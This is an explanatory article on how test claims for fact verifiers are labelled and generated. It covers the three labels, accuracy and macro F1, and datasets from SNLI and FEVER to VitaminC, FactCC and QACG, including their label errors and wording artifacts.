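# Generating synthetic claims to test fact verifiers: entailed, contradicted and not-enough-info claims

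## What a claim verifier decides and what the three labels mean

A claim verifier is a program that takes a claim and some evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't contain enough information to tell. The evidence may be a news article, a table, a database or a few web pages that the program has looked up itself. Most verifiers are now language models, either general-purpose ones with a suitable prompt or small ones trained for this one job.

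Newsrooms have long wanted claim verifiers to check public statements. A more recent use is to check text written by language models, which can contain fluent but unsupported statements. According to *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small verifier of the same name, a model-written biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 separate facts, so comparing each fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. Developers also use the verdicts to score language models, and a common measure of factuality is the share of claims in a model's answers that are supported. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, add that verifiers serve as reward models, which grade a language model's output during training, so a verifier's errors are passed on to the model being trained.

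Anyone who relies on a verifier therefore needs to know how often it is right, which means testing it on claims whose correct labels they already know. However, when Seo and colleagues sampled 1,749 examples from 14 public benchmarks, they found about 7% mislabelled and another 9% ambiguous. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, a later and larger version of MiniCheck dropped from second to fifth among nine models.

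### The three labels

A label belongs to a claim and its evidence together, never to the claim alone. Write *c* for the claim and *E* for the evidence. A verifier computes a function *f*(*c*, *E*) with three possible values:

- *Entailed*: *E* is enough to conclude that *c* is true.
- *Contradicted*: *E* is enough to conclude that *c* is false.
- *Not enough info* (NEI): *E* settles *c* neither way.

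In the prompt that *Veri-R1* (2025) gives its verifier, a supported claim must be consistent with the evidence, and the evidence must be enough to confirm it. The second condition matters because many not-enough-info (NEI) claims are also consistent with the evidence.

Take an invented railway bridge, with two sentences as the whole of the evidence:

> The Veldmoor Bridge first opened to trains in 1932. The engineer Ada Lindqvist designed it.

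A question that goes with this source is "In what year did the Veldmoor Bridge first open to trains?" Its gold answer, meaning the answer that everyone involved takes as correct, is 1932. Here is one claim per label:

- Entailed: "The Veldmoor Bridge first opened to trains in the 1930s."
- Contradicted: "The Veldmoor Bridge first opened to trains after 1945."
- NEI: "The Veldmoor Bridge cost more to build than its owners had planned."

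If an editor changed 1932 to 1951 in the source, the entailed and contradicted claims would swap labels, even though their wording stayed the same. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, built a dataset around edits of this kind, most of them real revisions to Wikipedia. One of their claims is "Spayed animals gain weight", which an older version of a Wikipedia sentence supports and a newer version describes as superstition. A classifier trained on older, crowd-written claims changed its verdict on only 56% of such pairs. Adding the revision pairs to its training raised this to 86%. The first classifier was evidently labelling many claims without relying much on the evidence.

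Under the guidelines of *FEVEROUS* (2021), a dataset that uses Wikipedia text and tables, a claim with several parts is supported only if the evidence verifies every part, but it is refuted if the evidence refutes even one. For example, if the evidence shows that a bridge first opened in the 1930s but doesn't cover its cost, "The bridge first opened in the 1930s and cost more than planned" is NEI, while "The bridge first opened after 1945 and cost more than planned" is contradicted.

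How much evidence it takes to contradict a claim varies from dataset to dataset. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, wanted "Shakira is Canadian" labelled NEI against a sentence that describes her as Colombian, because a person can hold two citizenships. *FEVEROUS* relaxed that demand, on the ground that it led to counter-intuitive labels. (This is why the bridge "first" opened in 1932. Bridges close and reopen, and without that word a strict annotator could call the contradicted claim NEI.)

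### True given the evidence, true in the world

None of these labels settles when trains really began to cross the Veldmoor Bridge. The source might contain a misprint. Every combination of label and real-world truth is possible:

| Label against the source | True in the world if | False in the world if |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed: opened in the 1930s | the source has the year right | the source is wrong and the year was 1951 |
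| Contradicted: opened after 1945 | the source is wrong and the year was 1951 | the source has the year right |
| NEI: cost more than planned | the builders overspent | the builders kept to their budget |

An entailed claim can be false, or a contradicted claim true, only if the evidence is wrong. A not-enough-info (NEI) claim can be either true or false even when the evidence is correct.

Researchers who study model errors draw the same distinction using different terms. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers 1998 when the context says Google was founded in 2001. The answer is correct, but the context contradicts it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) separates "intrinsic" hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the source, from "extrinsic" ones, which add material from elsewhere. These correspond roughly to contradicted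 and NEI. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes that extrinsic additions are often accurate. A true fact that a model adds to its summary from memory is still an NEI claim.

A label can also stop matching the world as facts change. In *ClaimDB*, Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues (2026) base claims on databases and tie every label to a fixed copy of the data, because the five schools with the lowest enrolment, for example, may be different schools by now. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) attach a reference date to each label for the same reason in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. By their count, 46% of the questions behind their claims have answers that can change over time.

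### Other names, and what a merged label hides

Entailed claims are also called "supported", and contradicted claims "refuted". Not-enough-info (NEI) claims have the most names, including "neutral", "unverifiable", "insufficient", "not enough evidence" and "not found". "Neutral" is the usual term in natural language inference, the older task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *SynClaimEval* (2025) uses "verifiable", "contradictory" and "unverifiable" for the three labels.

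The label "not supported" means different things in different papers. In *HoVer* (2020), a dataset of claims that take several documents to check, it covers both contradicted and NEI claims. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026), which checks reviewers' comments against the manuscripts under review, also has a separate "Not Determined" label, so its "Not Supported" must have a narrower meaning.

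There are reasonable grounds for merging the contradicted and not-enough-info labels. *HoVer* did so because annotators place the line between them differently. In its example, the claim is that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director, and the evidence is about a 2010 film by an English director. The nationalities conflict, but Bale could have made another film that year. *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark of model errors, dropped its neutral label after finding that it caused most of the disagreement between annotators. *MiniCheck* ignores the contradiction class because contradictions are rare in its test data. A yes-or-no label is also enough for a developer who only wants to catch sentences that a document doesn't support. For this task, *FactCG* (2025) calls a claim grounded if a generic reader would affirm "According to doc, *c* is true", and ungrounded if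 it conflicts with the document or cannot be verified against it.

Merging the refuted and insufficient labels hides what kind of mistake a model makes. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had gpt-5-mini, a small 2025 model, write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, and had a judge model (a language model that checks claims) compare the contents with Wikipedia. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, the judge model found 68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% insufficient. If the last two labels are merged, gpt-5-mini looks wrong about a third of the time. Keeping them separate shows that about 98% of the claims Wikipedia can settle are supported. The 1.2% is the least reliable of the three figures. In a sample of 99 verdicts, the judge model labelled 33 claims refuted, while a human annotator gave only 24 that label.

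Professional fact-checkers make the opposite mistake. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset built from fact-checking articles, notes that many agencies rate a claim as refuted merely because no supporting evidence exists. Its annotators were told to label such claims "not enough evidence" instead. Some systems have no label for open cases. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) warns that a verifier limited to "support" and "refute" will misclassify claims whenever the evidence is inconclusive, incomplete or conflicting.

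### Three readers

The generator of a test claim is the person, program or language model that writes it. The intended label is the label the generator was supposed to produce, and label validity is whether the evidence warrants that label. What someone checking validity can confirm depends on the material they have. For example, three careful readers might check the three bridge claims, one with the two-sentence source, one with only the question and its gold answer, and one with neither.

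| Intended label | Reader with the source | Reader with the gold answer | Reader with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed | confirms | confirms | cannot confirm |
| Contradicted | confirms | confirms | cannot confirm |
| NEI | confirms | cannot confirm | cannot confirm |

The year 1932 shows that the opening was in the 1930s and not after 1945, but it doesn't give the building costs. An NEI label means that nothing in the source settles the claim. A reader who has only the gold answer can't tell whether a claim about the costs should get that label, because the source might discuss them.

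A generator that has seen only the question and the gold answer might try to write another NEI claim and produce "Ada Lindqvist designed the Veldmoor Bridge." The reader with only the gold answer sees no problem with the NEI label, but the reader with the source sees that the claim is entailed. The intended label is therefore invalid, and a verifier that correctly labels the claim as entailed will lose a point.

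An expert on railway bridges might know that the Veldmoor opened in 1932, but that wouldn't settle the claim's label, which depends on a source the expert has not read. Theologitis and colleagues ran a version of this test on gpt-5-mini. It labelled 82.7% of claims correctly with access to the databases and 36.7% without them. Guessing among three equally common labels would get about 33% right.

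### Accuracy and macro F1

Those percentages are accuracy, the share of all claims that a verifier labels correctly. Accuracy is easy to interpret, but it can be high even when a verifier does badly on a rare label, so many evaluations also report macro F1.

To compute it, take one label at a time. Precision is the share of the verifier's uses of that label that are correct. Recall is the share of the claims truly bearing that label that the verifier finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is low if either one is low. Macro F1 is the plain average over the labels:

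Macro F1 = (F1 for entailed + F1 for contradicted + F1 for NEI) / 3

Averaging F1 across the three labels matters when one label is rare. The benchmark in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) has 858 entailed claims, 1,025 not-enough-info (NEI) claims and only 152 contradicted ones. A verifier that labelled all 152 contradicted claims NEI but got everything else right would have an accuracy of 92.5%. Its F1 scores would be 1 for entailed, 0 for contradicted and about 0.93 for NEI, giving a macro F1 of 0.64.

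Macro F1 and accuracy can also differ on a perfectly balanced test. In the results of Theologitis and colleagues, the older model gpt-4o-mini has a macro F1 of 0.503 but an accuracy of only 0.445. It found just 10.7% of the NEI claims, but that alone does not explain the gap. Judging from its precision and recall, it seems to have returned a label for only about 630 of some 1,000 claims. (A run with more than 20 database queries counted as a failure.) A missing answer lowers recall and accuracy but not precision, so it reduces macro F1 less than accuracy.

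### Why generate claims at all

Few natural claims, the ones that people and models make for their own purposes, are contradicted, so collecting enough of them to test a verifier is expensive. Niwa and colleagues collected 1,913 claims from eleven language models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media, where many false claims might be expected. Annotators found 48.6% of the claims supported, 29.2% NEI and only 13.1% refuted; most of the rest were opinions and other statements that can't be fact-checked. Each claim cost about $7.50 to label because nobody had checked it before. At those rates, finding 1,000 naturally refuted claims would require labeling about 7,650 claims, for about $57,000.

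Contradicted claims are even scarcer in science. *Fact or Fiction* (2020), which introduced the SciFact dataset, took its claims from sentences that cite a paper. A paper normally supports the sentences that cite it, so an expert had to write negations to get contradicted claims. All 152 contradicted claims in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, a benchmark from November 2026, come from SciFact, because its other source of claims has none. Probably almost all of them were therefore written specifically to be contradicted.

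Most claims are supported in some datasets but not in others. Across the datasets that *MiniCheck* brings together, the share of test claims that are unsupported ranges from 10% for one set of news summaries to 77% for a set of model-written reasoning steps. "Unsupported" here covers both not-enough-info and contradicted claims, and contradicted claims are the rarer of the two.

A generator works in the opposite direction from a verifier. It starts with a label and writes a claim to fit, so each claim already has a label. In *CLIPPER*, Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025) generated true and false claims about novels for $0.05 each, compared with $1.70 for each claim written by people who had read the whole book. The human claims were harder because they often depend on details missing from the outlines used to generate the synthetic ones. A generated claim may also fail to match its label if the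 generator makes a mistake. When Pham and colleagues checked 66 of their claims by hand, 9.1% were invalid, either because they were wrong about the book or because they belonged to a flawed true/false pair.

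## Claims written by people, 2015 to 2021

Before language models could write test claims, researchers paid people to write them. For the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), released in 2015, crowd workers wrote one sentence to fit each label. For FEVER, released in 2018, annotators wrote claims without aiming for a label, and the claims were labelled later in a separate step. In both datasets, the wording of a claim often reveals its label. Researchers noticed this only after they had trained many models on the data.

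### SNLI: one sentence per label

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built SNLI from photo captions. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw captions without the photos. Using only a caption and "what you know about the world", a worker had to write three new captions. The instructions gave examples for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field":

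- Entailed: a caption that is "definitely a true description of the photo", such as "There are animals outdoors." The easiest way to write one is to leave out detail.
- NEI: a caption that "might be a true description", such as "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." Here the writer has to add something plausible that the original caption doesn't settle.
- Contradicted: a caption that is "definitely a false description", such as "The pets are sitting on a couch." The writer has to find something that can't be true at the same time as the original, since dogs can't run and sit at once.

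Researchers have since given these instructions to language models.

If one sentence reports a boat sinking in the Pacific and another reports a boat sinking in the Atlantic, they contradict each other only if they are about the same boat. SNLI's workers did not see the photos, but they could assume that all captions for a photo described the same scene, which removed most of these doubts.

SNLI has 570,152 pairs of sentences, and about nine in ten of them have only the label the writer intended. For the rest, which include the whole test set, Bowman and colleagues asked four more workers to choose a label. A label needed three of the five votes, counting the writer's, to win. The winning label matched the writer's in 91.2% of cases and differed in 6.8%. No label won in the other 2%. If the unchecked pairs are similar, nearly a tenth of the training labels would not win a majority.

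The workers disagreed most about NEI. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for NEI. For the caption "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella", one worker wrote "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella" as a caption that might be true. Two of the four checkers labelled the pair NEI, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction.

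### FEVER: write first, label later

Thorne and colleagues wanted claims that a system would have to check against the introductions of all Wikipedia articles. They gave each annotator a sentence from the introduction to a popular page and asked for claims about the page's subject, each containing a single fact. Claims based on that sentence alone would have been little more than paraphrases, but if annotators had drawn freely on their own knowledge, Wikipedia might have lacked the evidence to check their claims. As a compromise, annotators also received a "dictionary" containing the opening sentence of every page linked from the source sentence. Given a sentence listing India's neighbours and the dictionary entry for China, an annotator could write that India borders the world's most populous country, which China was at the time.

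The same annotator then altered, or "mutated", the claims in six ways. The guidelines illustrate them with "Barack Obama toured the UK":

| Mutation | Example | Relation to the original claim |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom | Same meaning |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK | Both can't be true |
| Substitute something similar | Obama visited France | Both can be true |
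| Substitute something dissimilar | Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner | Both can be true |
| Make more specific | Obama made a state visit to London | Implies the original, but doesn't follow from it |
| Make more general | Obama visited a country in the EU | Follows from the original (the UK was then a member) |

If the original claim is supported, rephrasing or generalising it should give another supported claim, and negating it should give a refuted one. The other three mutations don't determine the label. Obama did visit France, so anyone who assumed that a substitution makes a claim false would mislabel that example.

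In trials, most annotators struggled to write negations that did more than insert "not". Thorne and colleagues added examples, put all six mutation types on one screen and highlighted any mutation containing "not" to discourage its use. Thorne (2022) reports in *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims* that generalising led to claims too vague to check, such as "Chris Evans worked", and that dissimilar substitution led to nonsense, as when someone replaced "truck" with "cat" in a claim about articulated trucks. Annotators later flagged 12.4% of the dissimilar substitutions as ambiguous, compared with 1.6% of the unmutated claims, and Thorne excluded all flagged claims from the dataset.

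In a separate labelling task, the annotator saw the claim and the introduction to the page it came from, but didn't know which sentence the writer had used. They could also read the linked pages and add any other Wikipedia page. For a supported or refuted claim, they had to select the sentences that justified the label. If they found no such sentences, they chose "not enough info".

A FEVER label therefore never depends on what the writer intended. If an SNLI worker tries to write a contradiction and fails, the pair is mislabelled unless it is among the tenth that others checked. In FEVER, the next annotator may still correctly label a botched negation as supported or NEI. The drawback is that nobody controls how many claims get each label. FEVER's training set has 80,035 supported claims, 29,775 refuted and 35,639 NEI.

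FEVER has 185,445 claims. Thorne and colleagues had five annotators label 7,506 of them and measured a Fleiss's kappa of 0.6841, close to SNLI's 0.70 even though FEVER's annotators also had to find the evidence. The researchers checked 227 examples themselves and judged 91.2% of them correct in both label and evidence. Most of the faulty examples had the right label but not enough evidence, and 4 of the 227 (about 2%) had the wrong label.

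That is a low error rate, but NEI labels deserve more suspicion than the others. A supported or refuted label comes with sentences that anyone can reread. An NEI label means that no sentence in the collection settles the claim, and annotators decided this after a search that the guidelines advised them to keep to two or three minutes. Ordinary annotators had found 72% of the relevant sentences identified by expert annotators, who searched for all of them without a suggested time limit. Many of the misses were harmless (for "Akshay Kumar is an actor", one expert added 34 sentences, mostly film credits), but a single missed sentence can make an NEI label wrong.

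### Shakira, and evidence for claims that have none

"Shakira is Canadian" is labeled NEI in FEVER because the dataset's labels require explicit evidence. A sentence calling her Colombian wasn't enough to refute the claim, but one saying that Canada had denied her citizenship would have been. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to err on the side of caution and not to use their own knowledge of the world.

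The annotators applied the same principle to other cases. A page that calls someone an actor doesn't refute the claim that they were a lawyer, because people can have several jobs. A page refutes the claim that someone appeared in a film only if it shows that they were born after the film's release or made their acting debut well after it. A page that gives a different birthplace does refute a claim about where someone was born, because a person can be born in only one place.

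The rule is not clear-cut, because it takes world knowledge to know that people can hold two citizenships but have only one birthplace. The guidelines allowed "common-sense reasoning" and forbade "world-knowledge", and annotators had to guess the boundary between them. Writers could use their own knowledge when mutating claims, so a labeller could be obliged to mark a claim NEI even though its writer had intended it to be plainly false. *FEVEROUS*, a 2021 successor with several of the same authors, replaced the rule with a question to the annotator: "Would you consider yourself misled by the claim given the evidence you found?" For the Shakira claim the answer is yes, so it is refuted. The resulting labels are more natural, but they depend partly on what an annotator expects a Wikipedia page to mention.

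NEI claims caused a second problem because a classifier learns from claims paired with evidence, and annotators had found no evidence to record for FEVER's NEI claims. As makeshift solutions, Thorne and colleagues tried pairing each NEI claim with a sentence from the page a search ranked most similar to it, or with a random sentence from anywhere in Wikipedia.

In the full system, which had to find the right evidence as well as the right label, accuracy was 32.6% after training on nearest-page sentences and 23.5% after training on random ones. The order was reversed when the classifier was given its evidence directly, with 80.8% accuracy for nearest-page sentences and 88.0% for random ones. A random sentence is almost always about a different topic from the claim, so the classifier could spot NEI claims by noticing that the two texts were unrelated. In real use, a search step usually supplies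 evidence on the right topic, even when that evidence doesn't settle the claim. Classifiers trained on random sentences tended to label such claims supported or refuted.

*FEVEROUS* avoided the problem by making annotators record the most relevant evidence for NEI claims too. Only about 5% of its 87,026 claims are NEI, but annotators found these the hardest to agree on. In a third of the disagreements between pairs of annotators, one of them had chosen NEI. When both annotators had selected identical evidence, kappa rose from 0.65 to 0.92, so most of the disagreement came from finding the evidence rather than judging it.

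### Guessing the label without the evidence

In 2018 two groups independently tested whether a classifier could predict a claim's label without seeing the evidence. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained fastText, a simple text classifier that uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on SNLI's claims and labels without the captions the claims were written for. Since a label depends on both the claim and its evidence, a claim-only classifier should do no better than always choosing the most common label, which would get 34.3% right. The classifier got 67.0% right on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI, a later dataset made in the same way from more varied texts, where the baseline was 35%.

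The typical words for each label show how the workers had gone about the job:

- Entailed claims often contain general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", or "at least" in place of an exact number.
- NEI claims often contain added detail, such as "tall", "sad", "first" or "favorite", and reasons or purposes.
- Contradicted claims often contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". "Sleeping" is another sign, because it contradicts almost any activity. So is "cat", probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

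Length helps too. The median NEI claim has nine words, whereas 60% of entailed claims have seven or fewer.

Some of these habits may come from the instructions, where the dog example changes dogs to "animals", puts them "outdoors" and adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". Workers who had to produce sentences quickly seem to have copied these kinds of changes. One caption describes a woman who is selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed claim is "There are at least three people on a loading dock." In the NEI claim she is selling the sticks "to help provide for her family", and in the contradicted one she is "not taking money for any of her sticks". Each claim is sound and correctly labelled, but across the whole collection certain words appear with certain labels far too often.

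Gururangan and colleagues tested whether ordinary models used the same clues by splitting SNLI's test claims into those their claim-only classifier had got right and those it had got wrong. The best of three models that saw the captions scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Some of that gap may exist because the second group is harder in other ways, but it's large enough to suggest that the models were relying on wording that gave away the label. Deleting the easy examples isn't a simple fix, because it can create new clues. Removing every contradicted claim that contains "no", for example, makes "no" a sign that a claim is *not* contradicted.

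The other group ran a claim-only test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018). Their classifier scored 69% on SNLI, about double the baseline. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets where people had written a claim to fit a given label. On three of the five datasets where people had only judged ready-made pairs, the classifier did no better than the baseline. However, Poliak and colleagues saw no consistent trend by how the datasets were built, and one dataset that a program had built from templates was also easy to guess. The results therefore don't establish that writing claims to order is what causes giveaway wording.

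FEVER is a better test of that explanation, because its writers weren't given a target label. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, a language model widely used at the time, on FEVER's claims without the evidence. It labelled 61.7% of them correctly, where guessing would get 33.3%. The best system in their comparison that used evidence got 69.7%.

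To find the responsible phrases, they ranked pairs of neighbouring words by local mutual information. For a phrase *w* and a label *l*, this is

LMI(*w*, *l*) = *p*(*w*, *l*) × log( *p*(*l* | *w*) / *p*(*l*) )

The logarithm is large when the phrase makes the label much more likely than usual. Multiplying by *p*(*w*, *l*), the frequency with which the two occur together, keeps rare phrases from dominating the list. "Did not" ranked highest for refuted claims and went with that label 83% of the time in the training data. The figure was 90% for "yet to", 88% for "failed to" and 87% for "refused to". Separate labelling had protected FEVER's labels, but the wording of claims was still correlated with them, because a writer told to negate a claim uses negative phrases whoever labels it later. The highlighting of "not" may even have encouraged phrases such as "yet to" and "failed to".

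Schuster and colleagues tested whether BERT's success came from facts learned outside FEVER. They used an older kind of classifier and gave it either word representations learned from a huge amount of text or random ones. The random version had no source of facts beyond FEVER itself but still scored 54.1%, against 57.3% for the other, so most of the success came from wording.

The clues were much weaker for NEI, where the top phrase, "worked with", appeared with the label only 40% of the time. Consistent with this, *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reported that a claim-only version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 61.5% on all three labels but 79.1% when the NEI claims were removed. With evidence, the scores were 88.9% and 92.2%.

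Later dataset builders watched from the start for wording that gives away a claim's label. Schulte, Binau and Derczynski (2020), in *Maintaining Quality in FEVER Annotation*, proposed two measures for detecting it and noted that tired writers can introduce such patterns unintentionally. The *FEVEROUS* team tracked links between words and labels during annotation. Their classifier, given only the claims, scored 58%, slightly above the 56% from always answering "supported".

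A low claim-only score can also be a sign of bad data. If a dataset's labels were shuffled at random, for example, a claim-only model would do no better than chance. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) tried new ways of eliciting claims and got lower claim-only scores than with the standard method, but warns that the reason may just be that the new data is of lower quality.

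### Giving the same claim opposite evidence

Rather than hunt down every telltale phrase, Schuster and colleagues made the phrases useless. They took a FEVER claim with its evidence and wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that stated a conflicting fact. Each claim then went with each piece of evidence:

| Evidence | "Tim Roth is an English actor" | "Tim Roth is an American actor" |
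|---|---|---|
| Original: Roth is an English actor and director | Supported | Refuted |
| Invented: Roth is an American actor and director | Refuted | Supported |

Every claim appears once as supported and once as refuted, so a classifier that ignores the evidence gets exactly half right, however the claim is worded. Because the evidence is invented, facts about the real Tim Roth are also an unreliable guide to the correct label.

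The 239 original pairs were expanded into a "symmetric" test set of 956. BERT, trained on FEVER with evidence, scored 86.2% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims but 58.3% on the symmetric set. The best FEVER system's score dropped from 81.8% to 58.7%. Giving more weight in training to claims that broke the usual pattern, such as supported claims containing "did not", raised BERT's score on the symmetric set by only about three points.

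Schuster and colleagues left NEI claims out of the test because they are easy to generate. But under FEVER's own rule for Shakira, a strict annotator would label both "refuted" cells in the table above NEI, since an actor can be both English and American. In a check of 285 pairs, two people who were allowed to answer NEI agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time, so most readers apparently don't apply the rule that strictly.

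In 2021 Schuster and colleagues extended the idea to VitaminC, a dataset of Wikipedia revisions that is large enough for training. When an edit changes a fact, the old and new sentences are often nearly identical but disagree. Annotators checked 304,671 revised sentences and found that 35% changed a fact. For each of these, writers produced two claims where they could, one that only the old version supports and one that only the new version supports. For example, one edit raised the reported sales of Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, so one claim puts sales below 5 million and the other puts them above. The writers had instructions to avoid copying exact values, because otherwise a verifier could pick out supported claims by matching words.

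These revisions gave 325,724 claim-evidence pairs. Another 163,180 came from FEVER claims whose evidence annotators rewrote by hand, as in the symmetric test. A classifier that saw only the claims scored 50% on the pairs from real revisions, the same as always answering "supported".

That 50% is close to the highest score possible without evidence. Each claim in this part comes with one sentence that supports it and one that doesn't, so a classifier that sees only the claim gives it the same label both times and must be wrong at least once. But the second sentence sometimes refutes the claim and sometimes leaves it open, because writers used NEI when they couldn't produce an outright contradiction. The score therefore doesn't show whether the wording still helps distinguish refuted claims from NEI ones.

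The new pairs were much harder for verifiers. A small language model trained on FEVER scored 95% on FEVER's own test but 55% on VitaminC's real revisions. Training on VitaminC instead raised the score on the real revisions to 86% and the score on the 2019 symmetric test from 81% to 90%. However, VitaminC's claims are narrower than FEVER's. In a sample of 100 claims based on real revisions, 48 were about quantities, because Wikipedia's editors update numbers most often. About 15% of all the claims based on real revisions are about COVID-19.

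## Claims made by rules and small models, 2019 to 2022

From about 2019, researchers used programs to write claims, mostly for training verifiers rather than testing them. The way a program built each claim determined its label. Suppose the evidence *E* entails a claim *c*, and an operation *T* always turns a sentence into one that can't be true if the original is. Then *E* contradicts *T*(*c*), and nobody has to read the result to label it. A program can apply *T* a million times at almost no cost. But the labels are reliable only if *T* always works, and few of the operations that researchers have tried do.

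### FactCC: edited sentences from news articles

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, wanted to catch errors in news summaries written by models. They had no labelled data for this, so they generated some, known as FactCC, from CNN and Daily Mail articles. Their program picked a random sentence from an article, which the article supports by definition. It also translated the sentence into another language and back to get a paraphrase. It labelled both versions consistent and then made four kinds of edit, each meant to produce an inconsistent sentence:

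| Edit | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Snow was predicted | Snow wasn't predicted |
| Number swap | the $12.6million lien | the $3.45million lien |
| Pronoun swap | his estranged wife | your estranged wife |
| Entity swap | Charlton coach Guy Luzon | Charlton coach Bordeaux |

The replacement names and numbers came from the same article. The program used only two labels, consistent and inconsistent, so it didn't have to separate contradicted claims from not-enough-info ones.

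This gave 1,003,355 training examples, about half of them inconsistent. A BERT model trained on them scored 74.2% on 503 hand-labelled sentences from real model-written summaries, counting both labels equally. The same model scored 52.1% after training on FEVER and 51.5% after training on MultiNLI, barely better than guessing. The edits probably helped because Kryściński and colleagues had studied the errors summarisers make, which were mostly in names, numbers and pronouns. The errors their classifier missed were mainly violations of common sense, which are easy for a person to spot but hard to generate with rules.

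### QACG: three labels from one passage

Question Answering for Claim Generation (QACG) covers all three labels by turning the evidence into questions first. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-shot Fact Verification by Claim Generation*, built it from two copies of BART, a language model that is tiny by today's standards. One copy writes a question to fit a passage and an answer. The other merges a question and an answer into a statement. The label follows from how the two fit the passage:

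- Entailed: the passage answers the question, and the claim uses the correct answer.
- Contradicted: the passage answers the question, but the claim uses an incorrect answer.
- NEI: the passage doesn't answer the question.

One of their passages lists honours given to Budapest, including Forbes's description of it as "Europe's 7th most idyllic place to live". The program handles it as follows:

1. For an entailed claim, it searches the passage for names, dates and numbers and picks one, here "7th", as the gold answer. BART writes a matching question, in effect "Where does Budapest rank among Europe's most idyllic places to live?" The question and answer become "Budapest ranks 7th in terms of idyllic places to live in Europe."
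2. For a contradicted claim, it keeps the question and replaces the answer. It looks up the five phrases most similar to "7th" in Sense2Vec, a collection of word representations, and picks one at random. The result is "Budapest ranks in 11th in terms of idyllic places to live in Europe."
3. For an NEI claim, it adds five random sentences from elsewhere in the same Wikipedia article, takes an answer from those and generates a claim as before. It then pairs the claim with the original passage alone. One result is "Budapest is the capital of Hungary", which is true but can't be verified from a list of honours.

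The contradicted claim has a stray "in", and both ranking claims omit the reference to Forbes. If another magazine ranked Budapest 11th, the claim labelled contradicted would be true.

Pan and colleagues generated about 796,000 claims from the Wikipedia articles behind FEVER's training set and trained RoBERTa on up to 100,000 per label. They compared it with the same model trained on FEVER's human-written claims. These are the macro F1 scores, as percentages:

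| Test set | Trained on FEVER | Trained on QACG |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, supported and refuted only | 95.1 | 78.1 |
| Symmetric test set | 85.5 | 77.1 |
| FEVER, all three labels | 87.8 | 62.6 |

The gap on supported and refuted claims shrank from 17 points to about 8 on the symmetric set, where wording doesn't give away the label. Part of the advantage of training on human-written claims was therefore that FEVER's test claims had similar wording patterns. With NEI included, the gap was 25 points. QACG was most useful where human labels were scarce. With 50 human-written claims per label, RoBERTa scored 78.6 on the symmetric set if it had first trained on QACG, compared with 52.9 otherwise.

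The entailed labels can also be wrong, if the passage doesn't answer the question. Human raters judged that it did for 89.5% of a sample of 100 questions. The figure was 63% for an older question generator, and replacing BART with that generator cut the verifier's score on the symmetric set from 76.1 to 62.3.

### When the replacement is also correct

Substitution can fail because the new answer may also be correct. Pan and colleagues give the example of the question "Who is the producer of Avatar?" The original answer is James Cameron, and a program might replace it with Jon Landau, who also produced the film. If the passage names both men as producers, it entails the new claim. If it names only Cameron, the claim is NEI. The passage doesn't contradict the claim in either case. The program rejects replacements that share too many words with the original answer, but this check can't catch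 "Jon Landau", which has no words in common with "James Cameron".

Pan and colleagues found two claims among 100 randomly sampled ones where the replacement was still a correct answer, and left them in as noise. This count doesn't include labels that were wrong for other reasons. They also don't specify whether all 100 claims were meant to be refuted. If the sample included all three labels in the proportions that QACG generated, only about 45 claims were meant to be refuted, and the rate of these errors among them would be above 4%.

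A later version of QACG did much worse. Drchal, Ullrich and colleagues (2023), in *Pipeline and Dataset Generation for Automated Fact-checking in Almost Any Language*, rebuilt it for Czech, English, Polish and Slovak. They had no equivalent of Sense2Vec for all four languages, so their program replaced an entity with another of the same type from the same paragraph. The first author checked 50 claims per label in English and Czech. Among the English claims meant to be refuted, 8 were malformed and 10 of the other 42 (23.8%) had the wrong label. In Czech, 12 were malformed and 13 of the other 38 (34.2%) had the wrong label. The English error rates for supported and NEI claims were 4.4% and 2.1%.

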